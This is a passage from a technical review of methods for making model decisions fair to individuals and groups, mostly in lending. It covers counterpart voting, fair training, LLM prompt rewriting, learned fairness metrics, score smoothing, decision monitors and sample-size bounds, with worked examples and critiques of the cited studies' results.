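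The proof holds for the formula, but Mohammadi and colleagues' printed algorithm differs from the formula when the vote is tied. The algorithm reverses the applicant's decision if at least half of the versions disagree with it. Suppose the protected attribute has two values, and the model approves one version and refuses the other. For each version, one of the two decisions disagrees with its own, so the algorithm reverses both. The refused person gets the loan, the approved person loses it, and the two decisions still differ. With a single two-valued attribute, every disagreement is a tie, so the printed algorithm would never remove one. Returning the same fixed answer for every tie, as the formula does by returning 1, would fix this.

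That fixed answer decides every disputed case when the attribute has two values, because the vote is then either unanimous or tied. If 1 means approval, the lender approves both versions. If the developer has used 1 for "likely to default", the lender refuses both, which is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues criticise. A lender should choose the rule for ties deliberately instead of letting it depend on how somebody coded the data.

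With more attributes, the equal weights become questionable too. One of the datasets records 41 native countries, and each gets the same number of votes regardless of how many people come from it. Many of the versions describe people who are very rare in reality, such as a widowed 17-year-old. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that future work restrict the search to realistic combinations.

The proof requires only that $g$ return a definite answer for each input, so the vote also works for an adapted predictor if the model is adapted separately to every version of the applicant. However, the solver's encoding describes one network with fixed weights, so a lender that adapts its model would have to run the complete procedure for each version. This is practical for two versions but not for thousands.

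### Accuracy and time on three datasets

Mohammadi and colleagues tested FETA on three public datasets. The number of versions in the table is based on the attribute values they list, with age counted in whole years.

| Dataset | Prediction | Protected attributes | Versions of each person | People with a conflicting counterpart | Decisions changed by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Good or bad credit risk | Age, sex and marital status, foreign worker | 456 | 29.8% | 8.9% |
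| IPUMS Adult | Income above $30,000 | Age, marital status, race, native country, sex | 212,380 | 89.4% | 24.4% |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | Race, gender | 6 | 41.2% | 17.5% |

On IPUMS Adult, nearly nine in ten people would have received a different prediction under some other combination of protected attributes. But a person counts as a conflict if even one of over 200,000 combinations changes the prediction, so the share of decisions that the vote changed better indicates how many people the model treated differently from most of their counterparts.

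Enforcing the vote on the original networks reduced accuracy by 2.5 percentage points on German and by more than 8 on the other two datasets. On IPUMS Adult, the figures imply that about two-thirds of the changed decisions had been correct.

To reduce this loss, Mohammadi and colleagues retrained each network before applying the vote. For each sampled training example, the solver found the conflicting counterpart whose predicted probability differed most from the original person's. They added that counterpart to the training batch with the original person's recorded outcome, and repeated the search as the network changed. Because the search is slow, they sampled only 1% of the IPUMS Adult data and 2% of the Law School data.

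| Dataset | Original network | Vote on the original | Retrained network | Vote on the retrained | Network without the attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 76.7% | 74.2% | 75.7% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| IPUMS Adult | 81.6% | 73.2% | 80.0% | 79.5% | 78.9% |
| Law School | 82.7% | 74.4% | 85.0% | 84.1% | 74.2% |

Retraining alone reduced the share of people with a conflicting counterpart to 17.7%, 15.3% and 7.6%, but only the vote reduces it to zero. With both retraining and the vote, accuracy was at most 2.1 points below the original network's. On Law School it was higher, probably because the original network was not fully trained. Mohammadi and colleagues describe that dataset as tricky to train on, and any extra training might have helped.

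Retraining also cut the prediction time on IPUMS Adult from about 120 seconds to 10, because the solver had fewer conflicts to count. On the other two datasets, a prediction took less than half a second with or without it.

In a separate comparison on IPUMS Adult, checking every version took 71.5 seconds per person and the solver took 9.2. The solver's time is close to its time on the retrained network, so the comparison probably used that network. If so, checking every version would have been faster than the solver on the original network, because its running time doesn't depend on how often the versions disagree. It could also take much less than 71.5 seconds. Running 212,380 versions through such a small network takes about 460 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in about a second in large batches. A lender with a small model and a finite list of attribute values may not need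 the solver.

### The objection that a blind model is fair for free

A "blind" model, trained without the protected attributes, needs no solver or vote to satisfy the definition for every input. Mohammadi and colleagues trained one, and its accuracy is in the last column of the table above. FETA with retraining was more accurate by 5 points on German, 0.6 on IPUMS Adult and 10 on Law School.

However, the comparison was unequal because the blind networks received only the retraining budget of 50 passes, over all of the German data but just 1% or 2% of the larger datasets. FETA's networks had already been trained for up to 500 passes over the full training data. On Law School, always giving the more common answer is 73.0% accurate, so the blind network at 74.2% had learned very little. The same is true on German, where 70% of the applicants are good risks. On IPUMS Adult, the difference is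 smaller than the variation between FETA's runs.

A well-trained model that was trained without the protected attributes should also do at least as well as the vote. The vote's output depends only on the non-protected features, so the best function of those features is at least as accurate as any vote. FETA could still be more accurate in practice if a network learns more easily with the protected attributes present, but this experiment can't show that it does. The case for the vote is stronger when a lender has bought a finished model and can't retrain it.

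Neither method deals with proxies, as Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2023) note. Proxies are features, such as postcodes, from which a model can infer protected attributes. Suppose 90% of group 0 live in postcode A, 90% of group 1 live in postcode B, and a model approves everybody in A and nobody in B. It approves 90% of group 0 and 10% of group 1, and it could learn the postcode rule without seeing the protected attribute. But an applicant's counterpart has the same postcode and so gets the same decision. The search therefore finds no conflict, and the vote doesn't change the decision.

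The two methods can still differ in how much the model relies on the proxy. Suppose the two groups are the same size, past records gave group 0 an undeserved advantage of 0.4 on some score, and postcodes are otherwise irrelevant. The share of group 0 is 80 percentage points higher in A than in B, so a blind linear model fitted to these records adds 0.32 to the score of everyone in A. A model that receives the protected attribute can assign the whole 0.4 to the attribute and nothing to the postcode. Taking the same vote or average for everyone then removes the advantage completely.

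FETA's retraining works against this benefit. It adds counterparts with the opposite attribute and the same recorded outcome, which makes the attribute less predictive and the postcode relatively more so. A lender worried about proxies might therefore prefer the vote on the original network, although it is less accurate on past records. FETA's guarantee is the same in both cases because it doesn't limit the use of postcodes.

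A check on counterparts can also miss bias in the training labels. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (Kim, Mitchell and Wang, 2026) tests whether a person's prediction would change if a few training labels were different. The search can start from people whose predictions already pass the counterpart check. For 38 of the 182 people examined in the German data, changing one of the 600 labels and retraining the network reversed the prediction. This doesn't prove that any of those labels was biased, and some predictions near the threshold would be fragile anyway. But if a label was wrong because of discrimination, a person and all their counterparts may receive the same wrong decision.

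### Proving the property before deployment

FETA repeats its checks for every applicant. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, try to establish the same property once, during training, so that predictions need no extra work. Proving the property for an already trained network is usually too hard. Biswas and Rajan (2023), in *Fairify*, developed a verifier that divides the input space into parts and simplifies the network separately for each. Zhang and Sun report that it found violations in 19 of 25 networks and reached no answer for the other six.

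They therefore start with a network that hasn't been trained. With weights close to zero, it gives nearly the same output for everybody, and Fairify can prove it fair. This took between 2 and 38 minutes on the six datasets they used. The training that follows is supposed to preserve the property. Each time the network trains on an example, the system keeps the recorded protected attribute with probability

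$$\frac{e^{\gamma}}{e^{\gamma}+k-1}$$

where $k$ is the number of possible values, and otherwise replaces it with another value at random. The developer looks for a $\gamma$ at which the average update favours no value of the attribute.

With this method, changing the protected attribute never changed the decision for anyone in the test sets. With ordinary training, it changed the decision for 74% of people in the Law School data. Accuracy was within half a percentage point of ordinary training on five of the six datasets, but on COMPAS it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training took about 2% longer, and a network with 8.4 million parameters also trained successfully.

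The proof is weaker than the phrase "correct by construction" suggests. Its main theorem is that a network is "expected to be" fair after one update, and the proof treats the network as linear for small steps. Zhang and Sun then state the result for the whole training procedure as an unqualified guarantee. In the earlier example of the logistic lender, every applicant gets the same decision as their counterpart only if the weight $w$ on the protected attribute is exactly zero. Randomising the attribute can make the average change in $w$ zero, but the change from any one batch will usually be slightly positive or negative. After one update, an applicant close enough to the threshold would therefore get a different decision from their counterpart.

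Choosing $\gamma$ is also difficult, because one number has to satisfy a separate equation for each relevant part of the network. Zhang and Sun's certificate holds only if a solution is found. They also don't report running Fairify on the trained networks, so the evidence that the networks are fair for every input is the theorem and the tests.

A comparison with a blind model, which never sees the protected attribute, would have been useful here too, but the paper doesn't include one. If $\gamma=0$, every value of the attribute is equally likely whatever the record contains, so the network trains on noise in place of the attribute. Removing the attribute serves the same purpose, and provably gives exactly the same decision to people who differ only in that attribute.

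Other training methods give narrower guarantees. LCIFR, an earlier method used for comparison by Zhang and Sun and by Mohammadi and colleagues, certifies fairness only in a region around each person. On the Law School data, it left 49% of test cases with a conflicting counterpart when gender was the protected attribute. *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) adds a fairness penalty to the training loss and then calculates provable bounds on how fair the finished network is. Khedr and Shoukry report improving fairness over the whole input space by 96% without a significant loss of accuracy. A lender can use such a bound to see how much unfairness may remain. This is a weaker guarantee than FETA's, but it requires no extra computation at prediction time.

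A lender can use the vote to make an existing model give exactly the same decision to people who differ only in a protected attribute, but each decision takes longer and accuracy may fall. Training methods don't slow down decisions, but they require a new model and, unless that model is blind to the protected attribute, records of the attribute. The law may also limit how a lender uses such attributes.

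### When the attribute is part of a text

A developer can remove the gender column from a table, but a biography may reveal gender through names, pronouns, clubs and schools, which makes it hard to blind a language model to protected attributes. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Wait, am I Being Fair?*, found that reasoning generally makes recent language models fairer, but that the models still sometimes apply group statistics to an individual and reach a biased conclusion by apparently logical steps.

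Cotta and Maddison (2025), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, looked for a property that a system could guarantee when it receives a text. Let $\hat Y(z)$ be the prediction that a person would get if their protected attribute were $z$. Requiring $\hat Y(z)=\hat Y(z')$ for each person is the strict standard that FETA meets. Their alternative, stratified invariance, requires only equal probabilities among people who share some further characteristic $S$:

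$$\Pr\{\hat Y(z)=y \mid S=s\} = \Pr\{\hat Y(z')=y \mid S=s\}$$

For example, a system might read biographies and predict whether each person is a nurse or a surgeon. If $S$ is the person's real occupation, the share of surgeons the system correctly identifies must be the same whether all of their biographies were about men or all were about women. Individual predictions may still change, because one surgeon's could become wrong while another's becomes right, leaving the share unchanged. The more $S$ reveals about each person, the fewer of these offsetting changes are possible. If $S$ captures everything else that affects the prediction, the property becomes the strict standard, under which no individual prediction may change.

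The method resembles a small randomised experiment on the query. The system identifies the protected attribute in the text, picks a new value $z^+$ at random, rewrites the text as it would have been with that value, and makes its prediction from the rewritten text. The proof considers the texts $x^+$ that this can produce. Let $X(z)$ be the text that a person would have with attribute $z$. Averaging over all the original texts in a group with the same $S$ gives

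$$\sum_x p(x^+ \mid x,s)\,\Pr\{X(z)=x \mid S=s\} = \Pr\{X(z^+)=x^+ \mid S=s\}$$

The original attribute $z$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the rewritten texts have the same distribution for every value of $z$, and so do the predictions.

This proof needs strong assumptions. The text and $S$ together must reveal the protected attribute exactly, and the system must be able to draw rewritten texts from the correct distribution. Cotta and Maddison call the second assumption their strongest, because training data rarely contain the same person's text with different attributes. The system also needs $S$, but in the occupation example $S$ is the answer to be predicted, so in practice a language model has to guess it first.

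Cotta and Maddison also suggest repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer to reduce random variation. However, the theorem covers only a single rewritten text, and a majority vote can break the property. Suppose a man's text always reveals whether he has a certain qualification, which 60% of people have, while a woman's text never mentions it. The system refuses only people whose text says they lack it. With one random rewrite, it approves 80% of both men and women. With the majority of three, it still approves 80% of men but about 90% of women. Each woman has an 80% chance of approval on every rewrite, and the majority vote raises this to about 90%. Each man is either certain of approval or has an even chance, and the vote changes neither.

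### Prompts that imitate the proof

Cotta and Maddison turned the procedure into a series of prompts, which they call out-of-context prompting. They first prompt the language model to rewrite a text so that a reader can't infer the protected attribute, then prompt it to add a randomly chosen value of the attribute. The model then answers the original question about the new text, and they usually take the majority of three such answers.

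The tests of out-of-context prompting used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, all old models by now. They covered nine combinations of task and attribute for each model, including the occupation task, toxic comments and doctors' notes. Bias was measured as the largest difference in the rate of positive answers between people with the same $S$ but different attributes. Out-of-context prompting reduced bias in 23 of the 27 cases, compared with 14 for the best of the six instructions to avoid bias and 13 for asking the model to think step by step.

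For toxic comments that mention Muslims or Christians, the difference in GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers fell from 0.34 to 0.06. On the doctors' notes, Llama 3's difference between employed and unemployed patients stayed at 0.20. Each measurement used 200 texts, often divided into four groups of 50, so a change of 0.02 can come from one text. The consistency across 27 cases is therefore better evidence than any single figure. Predictive performance usually changed little, though the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.10 in the worst case.

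The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover these measurements, because the language model may miss a subtle clue when it removes the attribute or add a stereotype when it inserts a new value. In most of the tasks it also had to guess $S$. A separate experiment directly measured agreement between individual counterparts, using invented people for whom Cotta and Maddison controlled every relevant fact. Giving the model more of those facts as $S$ generally increased the share of counterparts who received identical answers, but not to 100%.

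Gregio, Pons and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries*, use a simpler procedure, but no theorem guarantees its fairness. They asked Llama 3 8B to predict from COMPAS records whether each defendant would reoffend, then repeated the question with eight altered versions of each record. If fewer than 90% of the answers for the altered records matched the original answer, the system reversed the original answer.

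With eight versions, a single disagreement lowers the match to 87.5% and triggers a reversal. Suppose the eight versions cover every combination of the three altered features, and seven get the answer "will reoffend" while one gets "won't". Each version disagrees with at least one other, so the system reverses all eight answers. Seven now get "won't" and one gets "will", so the versions still disagree and the system has reversed the majority answer. One of the three features, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, isn't a protected attribute, and a court might reasonably treat it as relevant.

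The procedure nevertheless reduced several differences between Black and white defendants. Gregio and colleagues tried eight prompts, some with deliberately biased examples. With a prompt whose examples linked Black defendants to reoffending, the difference in true-positive rates fell from 0.32 to 0.09. But the difference in precision, the share of "will reoffend" predictions that are correct, increased with all eight prompts. Accuracy stayed close to the original 66%. These results are group averages, and they don't report whether defendants who differ only in the protected attribute get the same final answer.

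Results of this kind may also depend on the surrounding text. In *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose a pronoun for a person, then added context that should have made no difference. The models' answers shifted substantially, and even the gender of a pronoun referring to someone else could affect them. A lender that measured low bias with one prompt would therefore have to measure it again after changing the wording or adding documents to the application.

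## Giving similar scores to similar people

FETA's vote protects an applicant from unequal treatment relative to a counterpart, but not relative to a real person who earns £20 a month more. Metric-based individual fairness covers both cases by requiring that two people's scores differ by no more than the distance between them under a fair metric. A lender has to obtain that metric before it can enforce this requirement.

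### Where a fair metric comes from

Dwork and colleagues point out that many institutions already use some kind of metric, such as a credit score, which treats people with close scores as alike. They argue for making such metrics public. They also note that their method works with any metric, correct or not. This limits every guarantee in this section, because a proof of individual fairness doesn't establish that the metric is right. Suppose a metric counts postcodes and puts two applicants with identical finances 0.3 apart. A lender could then approve one with probability 0.80 and the other with probability 0.50 and still satisfy individual fairness under that metric. A metric that ignored postcodes would put the two applicants at distance zero and require equal probabilities.

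One way to get a metric is to ask experts. Few people could say how far apart two applicants are on a scale from 0 to 1, but many could say which of two others a given applicant resembles more. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, learn a metric from such answers. They assume that it has the form

$$d(x,x')^2 = (x-x')^\top K\,(x-x')$$

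where the matrix $K$ sets how much each feature, and each combination of features, counts. Experts may make mistakes, but they make fewer when the difference is clear. The chance that an expert finds person $i$ closer to $j$ than to $k$ is

$$\frac{e^{d(x_i,x_k)^2}}{e^{d(x_i,x_j)^2}+e^{d(x_i,x_k)^2}}$$

If the squared distances are 1 to $j$ and 2 to $k$, the expert picks $j$ 73% of the time. Olson and colleagues proved that their algorithm's estimate approaches the true $K$ as the number of people grows. They then trained classifiers to be fair under the learned metric and measured how much the error grew when they moved a person to a nearby point chosen to increase the error. The result under the learned metric was within 1% of the result under the true metric on all five datasets in the main text.

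Those experiments drew the true metric at random and simulated the experts from the same formula that the algorithm assumes. Real experts may share a prejudice, which the algorithm would learn as part of the metric. The method also needs many answers. In the tests, the algorithm received answers to half of all possible questions about 120 people, or roughly 840,000. At ten seconds each, answering them would take more than a year of full-time work.

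Other methods need less human input. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) uses absolute ratings of individuals because organisations may already have them on record. People find relative judgements easier to make, however. *Average Individual Fairness* (2019) describes earlier work in which a human judge only points out violations as they occur. If the judge's objections are consistent with a metric from a known family, the system quickly converges to the best fair policy.

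A developer can also learn the metric from examples. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) describes how to do this with either groups of similar inputs or pairs marked as similar or dissimilar. For biographies, a program can produce similar pairs by swapping "he" and "she". The metric is then trained to disregard whatever the swap changed. This needs no panel, but the developer must still decide which changes shouldn't matter.

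### Smoothing scores across a graph

Once a lender has a metric, it can use the smoothing method of Petersen and colleagues, which the earlier example applied to just two counterparts. In general, every person is a point on a graph, and the link between persons $i$ and $j$ has a weight

$$W_{ij} = e^{-\theta\, d(x_i,x_j)^2}$$

up to some cut-off distance, and zero beyond it. The constant $\theta$ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. If $\hat y_i$ is the model's original score for person $i$, the new scores $f_i$ minimise

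$$\sum_i (f_i-\hat y_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(f_i-f_j)^2$$

The first sum keeps the scores near the originals, and the second pulls similar people together. Setting the gradient to zero gives the exact solution

$$f = (I+\lambda \mathbb{L})^{-1}\,\hat y$$

The matrix $\mathbb{L}$, called the graph Laplacian, has each person's total link weight on its diagonal and $-W_{ij}$ elsewhere. The calculation doesn't need outcomes or the model's parameters.

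When one new person applies, the lender can hold everybody else's score fixed and minimise over the newcomer's score alone:

$$f_i = \frac{\hat y_i + \lambda \sum_j W_{ij} f_j}{1+\lambda \sum_j W_{ij}}$$

Suppose the model gives an applicant 0.30, while one neighbour with weight 1 has 0.60 and another with weight 0.5 has 0.70. With $\lambda=1$, the new score is

$$\frac{0.30 + 1\times 0.60 + 0.5\times 0.70}{1+1+0.5} = \frac{1.25}{2.5} = 0.50$$

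This objective needs no labels and is solved exactly at the query, so there is no step size or stopping point to choose. It changes the score instead of the parameters, so it is a form of output optimisation. The lender could still apply it to a tailored model, in which case $\hat y_i$ would be the score from the applicant's own adapted model, and the comparison with the neighbours' final scores would include the between-model gap.

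The result is a compromise, however, and can break the rule it is meant to promote. The first neighbour's weight of 1 means a distance of zero, so under the metric the applicant and that neighbour must have the same score, but they get 0.50 and 0.60. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't fully solve this, because the applicant's score then approaches the weighted average of the neighbours' scores, which is 0.633 rather than 0.60.

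Petersen and colleagues also tried enforcing the rule strictly, by finding the closest set of scores that satisfies the limit for every pair. They compared this with smoothing on a model that rates words as positive or negative, and that rated names typical of white Americans differently from names typical of Black Americans. For 663 words and 94 names, strict enforcement took seven minutes and smoothing took less than a tenth of a second.

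Smoothing also gave fairer scores at the same accuracy. The strict version limits how much the scores of any two words can differ, including "nice" and "ugly", whereas smoothing ignores pairs that are far apart. At 95% accuracy, smoothing broke many of the strict limits, but almost all of these violations involved pairs of distant words, and none involved two names.

### What holds in the limit

Petersen and colleagues prove that smoothing enforces a local form of individual fairness as the number of people grows. The theorem treats the score as a smooth function $f$ of a person's features and lets the neighbourhoods shrink, slowly enough that each still contains many people. With suitable scaling, the smoothing penalty then converges to

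$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \nabla f(x)\; p(x)\big]$$

where $\Sigma$ is the matrix that defines the metric, like $K$ above, and $p(x)$ is the density of people around $x$. The expression $\nabla f(x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \nabla f(x)$ is the squared steepness of the score, measured per unit of fair distance. A small penalty therefore means that the score usually changes little between people who are close together.

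The word "usually" is needed because the theorem limits only the score's average steepness. The score can still change sharply across inputs that few people have, since this hardly affects the average. The theorem also gives no figure for a finite sample, so a lender with 10,000 applicants can't use it to work out how steep the score can still be.

The factor $p(x)$ makes this worse for unusual people, because a region with a tenth of the density receives a tenth of the penalty per person. A normalised version of the method removes the factor in the limit. The proof for both versions assumes that the density stays above some positive minimum everywhere, but any real sample has gaps.

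If $w$ is the total weight of an applicant's links, their original score makes up a share $1/(1+\lambda w)$ of the new one. With $\lambda=1$, this share is 91% for somebody with a single neighbour of weight 0.1 and about 1% for somebody with a hundred close neighbours. An applicant with nobody inside the cut-off keeps the original score unchanged, however unfair it was. Members of small minorities may well have few neighbours.

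In the experiment with names, plain smoothing left less variation across all the names, but the normalised version left a smaller gap between the two racial groups. Petersen and colleagues suggest that plain smoothing concentrates on dense regions and can miss a small subset of names.

### Biographies and toxic comments

Petersen and colleagues ran larger tests with BERT, an early language model. In the Bios task, BERT predicted a person's occupation from a biography, and a prediction counted as consistent if it stayed the same after names and gender pronouns were swapped. In the Toxicity task, BERT flagged abusive comments, and a prediction counted as consistent if it stayed the same whichever of 50 identity words, such as "gay" or "Muslim", the researchers inserted. Accuracy in the table is averaged over classes so that common classes don't dominate.

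| Method | Bios accuracy | Bios consistency | Toxicity accuracy | Toxicity consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.846 | 0.942 | 0.809 | 0.614 |
| Smoothing | 0.830 | 0.986 | 0.803 | 0.835 |
| Normalised smoothing | 0.834 | 0.988 | 0.803 | 0.844 |
| SenSeI (fair training) | 0.843 | 0.977 | 0.791 | 0.773 |

Normalised smoothing cut inconsistent predictions on Bios from 5.8% to 1.2% and lowered accuracy by about one point. The improvement was much larger on Toxicity, but at least one identity word still changed the prediction for 16% of comments.

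These conditions were easier than a lender's would be. The batch included the altered copies, so each biography could be smoothed against its counterpart. On Toxicity, altered copies made up about 97% of the batch. An applicant's counterpart will rarely have applied to the same lender, although the lender could generate one and add it to the graph. The Bios metric also came from swapping gender words, much like the test itself. Toxicity was a somewhat harder test because its metric came from only 25 of the 50 identity words.

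### Tuning the parameters on the same objective

*Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning* (Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman, 2024) reports the closest published test of the 2021 suggestion. Its method first trains a logistic regression on labelled data with the smoothing penalty added. When unlabelled applicants arrive, gradient descent continues from the trained parameters on the penalty alone. All applicants in a batch share the resulting parameters, so there is no between-model gap, but each person's score depends on who else is in the batch.

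This objective has no term that keeps the predictions near the original ones, so a constant prediction minimises it. The tuning evidently stopped before the predictions became constant, because on the German credit data the model ranked applicants almost as well as an ordinary logistic regression (AUC 0.773 against 0.778). Its decisions still moved towards a constant. The false-negative rate rose from 52% to 74% and the false-positive rate fell from 13% to 5%, so the model predicted 1 about half as often as before.

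Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues define 1 as "grant the credit", so the model would refuse far more creditworthy people. But 1 may mean "refuse the credit" in the dataset, since 70% of the applicants are good risks and an ordinary model is unlikely to refuse half of them. In that case, the model would approve far more people who default.

The gain in fairness was small. Predictions stayed the same after a change of recorded sex for 96.3% of people, compared with 94.0% under the ordinary model. Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues therefore warn that consistency can make it look as if a fairness method has helped. Their own measure takes the share of pairs of similar people who had different outcomes but get the same prediction, and subtracts the share who would get the same prediction without the penalty. It showed a gain of 1.9 percentage points.

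That measure has a weakness too. The researchers set its threshold so that every pair counted as similar, which gives a constant prediction the highest possible score before the subtraction. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the tuning from that of the penalty in training. A rival method that applied the penalty only in training, to labelled and unlabelled people together, did about equally well.

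### Who applied first

The formula for a new applicant keeps earlier scores fixed, so the results depend on the order in which people arrive. The table shows the scores it gives the three people from the example in two orders of arrival, assuming the two neighbours are not linked to each other. The last column shows the scores when all three are smoothed together.

| Person | Original score | Applicant arrives last | Applicant arrives first | All together |
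|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.455 |
| Neighbour with weight 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.527 |
| Neighbour with weight 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.567 | 0.618 |

If the lender approves scores of at least 0.5, all three get a loan when the applicant comes last. When the applicant comes first, the lender refuses both the applicant and the closer neighbour, even though their finances are the same in both cases.

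A lender can avoid this by comparing every newcomer with one fixed reference group. Each score then depends only on the person's own application. Two newcomers at distance zero from each other have the same links to the group, so the formula divides the difference between their original scores by $1+\lambda w$. In the example, $1+\lambda w$ is 2.5, so a difference of 0.20 would shrink to 0.08.

The lender could instead require each new score to respect the metric exactly with regard to everyone it has already judged:

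$$f_j - d(x,x_j) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; f_j + d(x,x_j) \quad \text{for every earlier person } j$$

Some score always meets all these limits if the earlier scores satisfy $f_j-f_k \le d(x_j,x_k)$ for every two earlier people $j$ and $k$. By the triangle inequality, $d(x_j,x_k)$ is at most $d(x,x_j)+d(x,x_k)$, so no lower limit can exceed an upper one. This would guarantee similar scores for similar people across the whole sequence of applicants, but later scores would have to stay consistent with early mistakes.

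Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, analyze how much a decision-maker loses under this requirement. In their example, a bank enters a new market and knows only each applicant's age. If it lends the first 18-year-old a small amount, it must lend every later 18-year-old the same, even after it learns that young borrowers repay reliably. Except in trivial cases, the bank's total loss compared with the best fair rule grows in proportion to the number of applicants, so the average loss per applicant does not shrink toward zero.

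Gupta and Kamble propose a one-sided rule: nobody may be treated worse than similar people were earlier by more than the similarity metric allows, but later applicants may be treated better. A bank can therefore start with small loans to everybody and increase them for those who repay, once it learns who they are. Its average loss then shrinks towards zero in a wide range of settings. However, the bank learns little from small loans, because people seldom default on them, and large loans commit it to lending as much to similar people who turn out to be bad risks. Early applicants also have no claim if somebody just like them gets a larger loan a month later. Gupta and Kamble compare this with the law, where a new statute usually applies to future cases and leaves past rulings unchanged.

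### Checking each decision against past cases

A lender that doesn't want to alter its scores can still look for violations. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) introduces Clemont, a monitor that stores every past application and decision. When a new decision comes in, Clemont searches for earlier applicants who are within a set distance of the new one but whose decisions differed by more than a set amount. It returns all of them so that a human expert can compare the cases.

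The monitor uses only inputs and outputs, so it suits a lender that adapts its model to each person. Each stored decision came from that applicant's own adapted model, so comparing decisions accounts for the gap between models without requiring a bound on it. The monitor also works on large models, and Clemont has monitored image classifiers with more than 350 million parameters.

With the fastest search, a check took about a millisecond or less on the German, Adult and COMPAS data. For networks trained without a fairness method, 0% to 55% of decisions set off an alarm, depending on the dataset and network. Fair training generally lowered this share but didn't always remove the violations.

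The absence of alarms from a monitor is weaker evidence of fairness than a certificate. Gupta and colleagues show that a model that is fair for all inputs never sets off an alarm, but that there may also be no alarms because the pairs of people the model would treat unfairly haven't applied. An applicant with no similar predecessors won't trigger an alarm. An alarm also comes only after the earlier person has received a decision, and it doesn't indicate which of the two decisions was wrong. Smoothing would move the new score towards the old one even if the old one was the mistake, whereas an expert can reopen either case.

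Interest in such tools comes partly from regulation. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) designed a monitor for the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires, because they found existing tools inadequate for it. Users write the fairness property in a specification language that includes conditional probabilities, such as a group's approval rate.

### From a sample to people not yet seen

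Monitoring finds unfairness only after it has happened. To rule it out beforehand, a lender needs to know whether fairness among past applicants carries over to future ones. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, show that perfect individual fairness doesn't carry over in general. A rule can treat everybody in the training data fairly and still discriminate against a small group that happens not to appear there. They therefore allow a few exceptions. A rule $h$ is approximately fair if, for two people drawn at random,

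$$\Pr\big\{|h(x)-h(x')| > d(x,x')+\gamma\big\} \le \alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is a small tolerance and $\alpha$ the permitted share of exceptions. This version does carry over. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in a given class that meets the condition on the sample also meets it in the population, with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ larger by at most $\epsilon_\alpha$ and $\epsilon_\gamma$. The sample size needed is of the order of

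$$\frac{r^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon_\alpha^2\,\epsilon_\gamma^2}$$

where $r$ measures how flexible the class of rules is. Halving both margins takes sixteen times as many people. *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention* (2019) derives sample sizes for linear rules from the same definition. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, which proves a related result for demographic parity, separates how fair a rule's output is from how far one can trust the measurement of its fairness.

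Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't protect single people or small groups. With $\alpha=1\%$, a lender could treat 0.5% of the population unfairly compared with everyone else, because only about 1% of random pairs include exactly one of them. The guarantee is also weak when similar pairs are rare. If only one random pair in 200 is similar enough for the metric to constrain their scores, a rule could treat all of those pairs unfairly and still satisfy $\alpha=1\%$.

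Requiring perfect fairness can make learning impossible in practice. Rothblum and Yona construct one metric under which everyone has a hidden twin, someone at distance zero with the opposite outcome, and another under which everyone is far from everyone else. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell the two metrics apart. An efficient learner that must be perfectly fair therefore has to allow for twins even when there are none, and can do little better than guess. Adapting to each query wouldn't help, because a system that could find a person's twin could also tell the metrics apart. The construction is artificial, as Rothblum and Yona say, and a simpler metric may avoid the problem.

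The theorem requires a class of rules with limited flexibility, and nobody has shown that a tailored network belongs to one. A lender can instead test its finished procedure on people whose data it didn't use to build it, but testing random pairs reveals little. The lender can form 5,000 separate pairs from 10,000 people, but if only one pair in 200 is similar, only about 25 pairs test whether similar people get similar scores. Even if none of them shows a violation, the lender can be 95% confident only that the procedure treats fewer than about 11% of similar pairs unfairly. It would learn more by choosing pairs of similar people to test.

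The test also assumes that the procedure stays the same. This holds if a lender smooths scores over a fixed reference group, but not if it adds every new applicant to the graph. Its rule then changes with each decision, so a test from January doesn't cover the rule it applies in June.

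## Equalising group rates over a batch or a sequence of decisions

An approval rate is measured over a group, so a lender that wants to equalise rates has to decide on several people together or keep a record of its past decisions. Both approaches can give firm guarantees about groups, but they make each applicant's outcome depend on who else applies.

### Projecting a batch of scores

Troxell and colleagues decide on people together by adding a "fairness layer" to the end of a neural network. The layer takes the network's raw scores $z_i$ for a batch of people and returns the closest set of scores that satisfies the criterion. For demographic parity with tolerance $\epsilon$, it solves

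$$\min_{p} \sum_i (p_i - z_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\bar p_0 - \bar p_1| \le \epsilon$$

where $\bar p_0$ and $\bar p_1$ are the two groups' average scores. If the raw averages differ by $G > \epsilon$ and no other constraint applies, the solution moves everybody in a group by the same amount. With $n_0$ and $n_1$ people in the groups, the movements are

$$\text{group 0: } (G-\epsilon)\frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}, \qquad \text{group 1: } (G-\epsilon)\frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}$$

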